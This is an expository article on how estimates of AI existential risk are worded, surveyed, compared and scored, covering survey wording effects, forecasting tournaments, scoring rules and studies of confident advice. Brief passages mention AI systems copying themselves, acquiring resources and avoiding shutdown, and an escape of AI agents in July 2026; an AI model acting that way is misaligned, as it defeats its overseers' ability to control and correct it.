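He thinks campaigning for a treaty is pointless, while she thinks a treaty would cut the risk by 85 percentage points, so it may be the most useful thing anyone could work on. If most people with high estimates agree with her, but the public assumes they agree with him, their estimates could discourage people from trying to prevent an avoidable disaster. The page warns that high estimates could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way.

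### Other people's opinions

An independent impression is the probability a person reaches from their own reasoning. An all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to other people's views. Hinton gave both in a 2024 question-and-answer session. He said he thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He arrived at 10% to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

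Readers often see only one of Hinton's figures. Scribner gave the 10% to 20%, while the page from *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the "more than 50 percent". *The Problem* quotes the higher figure next to his 10% over 20 years but omits his explanation, so he might seem to contradict himself.

His two figures fit together quite well. One common way to combine two probabilities is to convert them to odds, multiply the odds and take the square root. Suppose Hinton's own view was 50%, or odds of 1:1, and his colleagues' view was 5%, or 1:19. The combined odds are 1:√19, or about 1:4.4, which is a probability of about 19%. Hinton didn't describe a calculation like this, but it shows that someone can think doom is more likely than not and still sincerely report a figure below 20%.

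Which figure to ask for depends on its use. A minister with only one adviser should want the all-things-considered estimate, because it uses more information. A minister who plans to average the views of 20 advisers should ask for independent impressions, or the average will count the same opinions several times, as in Max Harms's example of the jar of beans. Wikipedia labels Hinton's two figures by kind, but not most other people's.

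People who adjust their estimates to allow for others' views have to decide whose views to count. Scott Alexander writes that most alignment specialists are more pessimistic than he is, while most AI experts and most ordinary people are less so. He gives the two sides about equal weight, so his estimate stays the same.

### How wording changed researchers' answers

Surveys can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same question, but the wording still matters. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked different groups different versions of a question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reused the most general version, which 1,321 people had answered.

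| What researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that they do so within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question is narrower than the first. Both cover human extinction caused by a failure to control advanced AI, but the first also covers extinction that AI advances cause in other ways, such as through a war fought with AI-designed weapons. The answer to the last question should therefore be no higher than the answer to the first, yet its median answer was twice as high.

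Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, and some of the difference could be chance. But psychologists have often found that people judge an event more likely when the question supplies a cause, because the cause makes the event easier to imagine. A related error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone.

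The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the effect, since the mean rose by only about a fifth. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 5% and 10% are adjacent popular answers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

The 100-year limit made little difference. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

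Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that some questions asked people to assume that somebody would eventually build AI able to outperform humans at every task. The extinction questions in the table didn't include that instruction. But a 2022 survey question did, and it produced another much-quoted result, that 48% of 738 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

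These surveys are now mainly of historical interest because AI has advanced so much since. The experts' median in the newer LEAP survey is also 5%, but that is the probability of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, so the matching numbers don't show that experts' opinions have stayed the same.

### How the answer scale matters

Kestin and Soares gave their version of the question to people attending a talk about AI risk at Harvard in March 2026. Before the talk, the average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the 2023 researchers' average. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were probably already more worried than most people. But Kestin and Soares also changed the question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and by replacing the blank for a number with seven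 ranges.

The lowest range was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Kestin and Soares counted every answer in that range as 2.5%. They would have counted Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01% as 250 times its actual value. The average could not have fallen below 2.5%, even if everyone in the room had thought extinction was impossible.

The ranges may also have suggested what a normal answer looks like. Five of the seven were above 20%, and the middle one was 40–60%, or "roughly a coin flip". Someone with no firm opinion might have chosen a range near the middle. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the ranges, the word "unimpeded", the choice of audience and the advances in AI since 2023 may all have contributed to the gap with the researchers. Their data can't show how much each contributed.

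In the survey that titotal cites, answers shifted sharply the other way when people used the "1 in X" format, but the researchers had also given them examples of rare events, so the format may not explain the whole shift. A better test would randomly split one group and change only the answer scale.

### Comparisons that still work

When someone answers the same question twice, a difference between the answers can show a real change of mind. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that his estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. He revisits the steps in his earlier calculation, so readers can see which ones changed. He is now more hopeful that developers could catch a rogue superintelligence in time, though he still gives that only a 30% chance, so the increase must come from elsewhere in the calculation.

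Dan Hendrycks said in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. He didn't define doom, but he made the comparison himself, so he presumably meant the same thing both times. The odds he gave rose at least sixteenfold, from 1:4 to more than 4:1. Smaller changes can be meaningless. Christiano has said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without learning anything new.

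Kestin and Soares matched the answers 89 people gave to one question before and after the Harvard event. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The wording and the ranges were the same both times, so they can't explain the increase by themselves.

Two people's estimates can sometimes be compared even if they answered different questions. Extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction by 2100, so Hubinger must put the chance of extinction by 2100 above 10%. The founder of 15.ai puts it below 1%, so they disagree by a factor of more than ten. This comparison works because Hubinger gave the higher number to the narrower question. The same reasoning doesn't work for Hubinger and Irving, because Irving's 50% has no deadline and Hubinger might also say 50% without one.

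A difference in wording may also be too small to explain a gap between two estimates. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader compared a survey of people working on AI risk with an older one that asked people at a conference only for the chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction by 2100. The conference estimates were much lower. The narrower question could explain this only if the people at the conference thought extinction by 2100 made up less than a quarter of the total existential risk from AI. The reader found that unlikely and guessed that several small effects combined to cause the gap, such as noise and people knowing who was running the newer survey.

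## Can anyone show skill at estimating this risk?

Asking everyone the same question makes their answers comparable, but it doesn't show whose answer to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, who had excellent records on questions about the next year or two, and 89 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and biological threats. The organizers wanted to know whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether good short-range forecasters would give higher or lower estimates of long-range risks than the experts.

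### Four months of discussion

The institute's research director explains the format in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, superforecasters or experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. They could revise their numbers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation. The organizers couldn't pay anyone for being right about 2100, so they offered bonuses to people who argued persuasively and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

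The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The organizers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts on that risk | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural events, such as asteroids, cause extinction | 0.004% | about the same |
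| Extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% |

The experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' estimates overlapped a good deal. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and a quarter gave 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 1%.

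Karger finds the agreement about natural disasters informative. If experts exaggerated every small risk, they should have given higher figures than the superforecasters for asteroids too. The two groups disagreed only about risks without long records. This makes a general habit of exaggeration less likely, but the experts could still be exaggerating the danger from AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Practical problems may be part of the reason. In comments on the announcement, participants describe waiting a week or more for replies from teammates they knew only by username. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts may also have been more worried about AI than most people in their fields, since 42% of them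 had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants didn't converge because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views. If they had been weighing evidence carefully, sharing it should have moved them toward each other. The paper suggests they felt freer to seek confirmation on distant questions, where no result would expose their errors. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is a reason to be wary of the highest estimates, but it doesn't show that the lowest are right, since the skeptics hardly moved either.

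### Why the two sides still disagreed

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which had 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

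At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

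Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so the researchers didn't think misunderstanding explained the disagreement. They also looked for a crux, a question whose answer would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants by an average of 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

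The reason is partly mathematical. According to Karger, the skeptics saw about a 1% chance of such a finding, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, so if x is her estimate when no such finding comes,

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%

and x is about 0.09%. She thinks it is 99% likely that her estimate will barely move. People who disagree this much usually disagree about the crux as well, so neither side expects to learn anything that would change its mind.

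The skeptics and the worried group largely agreed that AI would become powerful and might eventually do severe harm. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the world by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

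A skeptic can therefore give a low p(doom) for 2100 and still worry seriously about AI. Several skeptics said they considered even 1% a high risk. But the skeptics also expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. The skeptics wanted to see real systems doing dangerous things, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is closer to that than anything that had happened by 2023.

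### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers. Four of the questions were about AI progress. Three asked about scores on standard tests of language models, and one asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

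| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, and Todd found the same in later forecasts. All four surprises were in the same direction, and a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused them all, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate failures.

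The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI don't necessarily mean they understood it better. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Experts were also further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They may have done better on AI because they expected most technologies to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so.

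Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical participant couldn't beat simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of the long-range risks, so trusting only the most accurate quarter of participants would give a reader no reason to raise or lower their p(doom). This is a weak test because there were so few questions, and the next large batch of answers isn't due until 2030.

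The errors about AI still matter, because the skeptics and the worried group in the follow-up study disagreed so much about timing. After the tournament, the organizers asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% the same people had earlier given for extinction from AI. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. The questions weren't worded identically, but the answers suggest that superforecasters who now expect faster progress should be several times as worried as they were in 2022. They also suggest that the experts would still give much higher estimates even if both groups agreed on when such AI would arrive.

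### Does knowing the arguments help?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field examined what AI experts know about the case for concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

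Respondents who knew the safety ideas were more concerned. Scalable oversight, for example, means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being shut down. The better respondents knew this theory, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which is about 0.05 when squared, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers.

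Field's summary understates how familiar the experts were with instrumental convergence. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that was the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the term.

Field suspects that skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each person one of four short passages to read, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story about AI, and then asked for their views again. The warnings had no clear effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the experiment was the only part of the survey that could have separated cause from effect.

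Another problem is that the sample of safety researchers was very small and came mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field was also a fellow. Their average ratings for the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, such as 1.86 (13/7) and 4.29 (30/7), which suggests that only seven of them answered.

Even a large, perfectly representative survey couldn't show which side is right. People who can define an astrological "ascendant" are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, just as people who can explain how a vaccine works are probably more likely to trust vaccines. Familiarity goes with belief in both cases, and only outside evidence shows that belief in astrology is mistaken. A skeptic could also use Field's results to argue the opposite. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so perhaps they were worried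 because they didn't understand how the systems work.

### Scoring a forecaster

A long enough record of predictions might show whom to trust. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. If q is the stated probability, the two most common rules are:

| Rule | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
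|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Logarithmic score | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier penalty of 0.95 and a logarithmic penalty of 3.77, while the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84 and 2.45. If AI had failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have done better, but only by 0.007 on the Brier score and 0.07 on the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty is capped at 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so under the logarithmic rule someone who says 0% for an event that happens can never make up the loss. Under both rules, people minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

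Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no track record can expose a habit of overestimating very rare events. To support this, they imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, on which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that the first had the better score.

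Their footnote explains where these figures come from. Call the 1% floor ε. The cautious forecaster makes mistakes only when the true probability p is below ε, which is on one question in a hundred, and even then her mistakes are tiny. With the Brier score, each one adds (ε − p)² to her expected penalty. Averaged over all her questions, the extra penalty is

Brier: ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

Logarithmic: about ε²/4 = 0.000025

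Luck has a far larger effect. Even a perfect forecaster's penalties vary a lot from question to question, with a variance of about 0.039 for the Brier score and 0.25 for the logarithmic score. The effect of luck on an average shrinks as the number of questions grows. For a 95% chance of the right result, the extra penalty has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages, so each forecaster has to answer

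N = 1.645² × 2 × variance ÷ (extra penalty)²

questions. That comes to about 2 billion with the logarithmic score and 2 trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor kept only the powers of ε, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, and dropped the constants. Their Brier figure is therefore about right, but their logarithmic figure is some 20 times too low. If anything, the correction helps their case.

A bigger problem is that this setup scores the two forecasters on separate questions. Tournaments normally compare people on the same questions, which cancels out most of the luck. The two forecasters would then give identical answers, and get identical scores, whenever the true probability is above 1%. Their scores could differ only on the remaining questions, and the variance of the difference falls to about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. The formula also loses its factor of 2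 because there is only one set of outcomes.

| Forecasts needed from each person | Narayanan and Kapoor | Different questions, constants kept | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 100 million | 2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier score | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

Only about 1,000 of those 80,000 to 110,000 questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, and an organizer could leave out the rest. These figures are rough, because the formula works best with larger numbers and only about five of the 1,000 rare events would happen, but the true requirement isn't much higher.

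A much shorter test would be enough to detect gross exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so her forecasts would already look doubtful.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable". Such errors would still be very hard to detect in practice. Nobody in the XPT faced anything like 1,000 questions about rare events, and few people would have the patience to research so many. AI forecasters, such as the models on the AIRO dashboard, might be able to. Smaller probabilities also require more questions. Catching someone who says one in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million takes about 30,000.

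Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI, and passing such a test wouldn't answer that objection. Failing it wouldn't explain the highest estimates, because someone who never goes below 1% would report a negligible risk as 1%, not as 10% or 25%.

They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. Since the penalty for saying zero can be infinite, they think someone who is unsure should choose a number near the top of their range. In a footnote, they state more accurately that the best choice is the mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The mean is about 1%, which is a hundred times the figure she thinks most likely, but it is also the figure a government would need to work out the expected number of deaths.

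### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100 for accuracy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) instead propose splitting skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to match them is to research it carefully too.

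They illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. The three would win if they all said zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to match her answer.

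In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021 predicted things like oil prices, the weather and Covid cases at the end of the month. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the group trying to match the superforecasters did as well as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

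This shows the method can work when the people being predicted have an incentive to be accurate. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes and would learn the answers within a month. In the XPT, participants predicted the views of others who had no such incentive, at least on extinction. Experts and superforecasters had also spent months on the question without converging, so participants couldn't assume, as Bob and Charlie do, that careful work leads everyone to the same number.

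The XPT's organizers asked people for their own estimates and for predictions of other people's. Those who predicted best tended to give lower estimates of every risk. That would favor the skeptics if skill at predicting people's estimates carried over to predicting extinction. But superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts' estimates. They came out ahead because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

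Narayanan and Kapoor point out a further problem with holding a second tournament. The XPT's medians are now public, so anyone who wanted to match the other participants could start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust slightly. The estimates might then converge without anyone having learned more about AI.

The method can also discourage people from using what they know. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But even a large team of outsiders couldn't find confidential research inside an AI company. An employee who had seen an alarming unpublished result would have a better chance of a prize if she forecast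 as though she hadn't.

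## Do audiences reward confident predictions?

Listeners who can't check a forecast may judge the forecaster by signs such as how sure they seem. A certainty premium is the extra attention or trust that a confident statement gets compared with a hedged one. Psychologists have looked for it mostly in studies of advisers who predict stock prices, ball games or strangers' weights. Applying their results to AI takes some guesswork, because extinction is very different from those subjects.

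### Selling advice

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied people trying to sell their advice. A *New Scientist* report, reposted by Crossing Wall Street in *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes Don Moore's experiment. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had chosen.

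The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave more precise answers as the game went on. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confidence affected their choices more than past mistakes did. When each buyer dealt with a single adviser and only had to decide whether to buy, the answers did not become more precise over time. Advisers were overconfident in both versions, which helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident.

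The buyers' preference for precise answers was reasonable. Moore pointed out that people tend to give narrower ranges on subjects they know well, so a precise answer is often a sign of expertise. That sign becomes less useful once advisers learn that buyers prefer precision.

Podcasts and published lists of p(doom) estimates also set forecasters side by side. A scientist who privately briefs a minister is more like the single adviser, and may feel less pressure to sound sure. But competition wouldn't necessarily push estimates up, since a guest can stand out as easily with 0.01% as with 99%.

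### Extreme probabilities

Paul Price and Eric Stone tested whether people prefer advisers who give extreme probabilities. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. The advisers correctly predicted the direction of the same number of stocks, but one gave more extreme probabilities than that record justified. Two-thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

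Suppose both advisers were right about 16 of the 24 stocks. One said he was 67% sure each time, and the other said 95%. Their average Brier penalties would be

67% adviser: (16 × 0.33² + 8 × 0.67²) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.22

95% adviser: (16 × 0.05² + 8 × 0.95²) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.30

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% for every stock would get 0.25, a better score than the adviser most students preferred would have got.

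Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) reports three experiments. In all three, participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme likelihood judgments. They thought this adviser knew more, and in the last experiment they also thought this adviser had been right more often. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat confidence as evidence of knowledge.

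### "I am not sure" and "57 percent"

An adviser can doubt their own judgment or say that the outcome itself is uncertain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) separated these two kinds of uncertainty in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In some of the studies, participants used advice based on betting markets to predict the results of that day's sports games.

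Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how participants judged advisers who worded their predictions differently. Some advisers said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, while others began with "I am not sure, but I think". Participants thought less of those who said they weren't sure. But they rated advice at least as highly as a flat prediction when it gave the Cubs a 57% chance, called the Cubs "more likely" to win, or predicted that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points in total. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was "probably", which participants disliked from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

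These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, perhaps because the two teams made different comparisons. Price and Stone's students chose between two sets of probabilities, one more extreme than the other. Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction that gave no number, so their participants may have valued the probability's extra information. Their predictions were also about sports, where fans know that the better team often loses. Their results don't show whether people would rather hear 57% than 90%.

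Five years later, the same researchers tested whether people follow uncertain advice as well as approve of it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn bonuses for accurate predictions. Ten studies were about sports, one about Covid deaths, and one about other people's survey answers. Participants made a prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess. In a typical study, half of them also saw a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true answer a stated percentage of the time. For example, the advice might be that two football teams would most likely score 45 points in total, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

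The interval made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. In the sports studies, it raised the share of choices that went to the adviser's guess by about three percentage points. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 studies, though it was often too small to be statistically significant. In one of the baseball studies, seeing the adviser's past predictions beside the results had a larger effect, raising the share by about nine points.

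P(doom) estimates have no such record, and the ranges people give for them also differ from those in the experiments. The experiments' intervals came from past data, betting odds or statistical models, and each surrounded a best guess. Most of the advisers were computer models rather than people. Shane Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" came with no best guess and no data, so these studies don't show how listeners would respond to it.

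### When confidence backfires

Confident advisers can lose their advantage when people learn they were wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, nearly all of them students, to guess weights from photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who picked one of 14 weight bands and said how sure they were, as a percentage. Confident advisers averaged 95% and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each guess.

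In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants learned for free whether the adviser had been right, some had to pay to find out, and some learned nothing. The table shows how credible participants found the advisers, on a scale up to 5.

| What participants knew | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser was right every time (first experiment) | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Adviser was wrong every time (first experiment) | 2.23 | 2.84 |
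| Nothing about accuracy (second experiment) | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When participants could check the advice, they rated advisers who were confident and wrong lowest. When they couldn't check, they preferred confident advisers whether or not the advice was good, and followed their advice more closely. On average, they moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way to an unconfident one's. Someone who guessed 150 pounds and heard 170 would end up at about 169 with a confident adviser and 162 with an unconfident one.

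This too can be reasonable. A random choice among 14 bands would be right 7% of the time, so an honest adviser who is 30% sure is useful, but much less so than one who is 95% sure. The results are more troubling for people who had to give up a lottery ticket to learn whether the adviser was right about the next photograph. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% gave up a ticket at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one, so confidence made people less likely to discover that it was unjustified.

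Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in advance, and the lack of a penalty for being wrong helps optimists more than pessimists. Suppose a man is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone by 2035, and a woman is 99% sure that it won't. If people are still alive in 2036, they will know that he was badly wrong, but if she is wrong, nobody will be left to think less of her. The man could protect his reputation by choosing a deadline in 2100, or none at all. He could also say 10%, since survival would then be the outcome he had expected. Smaller disasters could still embarrass the woman if she had predicted that AI would be harmless.

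Some advisers may exaggerate their confidence deliberately. Gaertig and Simmons cite research by Van Zant that connects overconfident advice with self-promotion, and they accept that advisers have some evidence for expecting this to work. People who give p(doom) estimates in public often have a book, a company or a campaign to promote, so they have a motive to exaggerate, though a sincere believer can sound just as confident.

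### Who is listening, and to what

Some audiences distrust confidence before they know whether it is justified. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers tended to take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that the outcome was predictable. High scorers might well distrust Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, but they might also distrust a flat claim that there is no risk.

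Price and Stone had found that people who enjoy hard thinking were more drawn to the extreme adviser, which seems to conflict with the other result. But enjoying hard thinking is different from noticing when an easy answer is wrong, so both results may be right.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers look more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An adviser who says 90%, 70% and 50% about three stocks can seem to know more than one who says 80% each time, despite being less confident on average. Interviewers who ask only for a p(doom) don't let their audience see whether a guest's confidence varies, but they could also ask about events in the next year.

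People may also resist a confident forecast because they don't like what it predicts. Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the tradeoff between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, asked 144 Americans to imagine they owned a small clothing business and had hired two analysts. One analyst was 80% certain of their sales forecast and the other was 76% certain. For some participants, the more certain analyst predicted 5% growth and the other predicted 1%. For the rest, the growth figures were swapped.

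Participants rated their preference between the analysts from 1 to 9, where 5 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the more certain one. The average was 6.6 when the more certain analyst was more optimistic, but 5.3 when that analyst was more pessimistic, which is too close to 5 to show a preference. Participants also found the more certain analyst less warm and less competent when the forecast was more pessimistic.

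This suggests that a confident prediction of doom may gain less than a confident reassurance. The test gave confidence little chance to matter, though, because the analysts differed by only four points in certainty but fivefold in predicted growth. Both also predicted that sales would rise, so nobody heard really bad news. A business owner hopes for high sales, whereas people who already fear AI may welcome a forecaster who agrees with them.

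### Sports pundits

The experiments put people in artificial situations, often with fictional advisers. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, looked for the certainty premium on Twitter. They collected over a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They counted a prediction that one team would "destroy" another, rather than "beat" it, as confident. They compared accounts' follower numbers, allowing for factors such as an account's age and how often it tweeted.

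| | Extra followers for perfect accuracy | Extra followers for consistent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professional pundits | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateur pundits | 7% | almost 20% |

Television networks don't choose amateurs, so Smith and Wooten conclude that the public itself wants confidence. The results for amateurs suggest that the demand doesn't come only from the media, but networks could still add to it by promoting the most confident professionals.

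The gap between 3.5% and 17% probably makes people seem to care less about accuracy than they do. ESPN's account made only 27 of the predictions and got 41% right. In 27 coin tosses, luck typically moves the share of heads about ten percentage points up or down, so 41% is weak evidence of how well ESPN predicts games. Followers couldn't have learned much from it either. A measure that is mostly luck will be only weakly related to popularity, even if people value skill highly.

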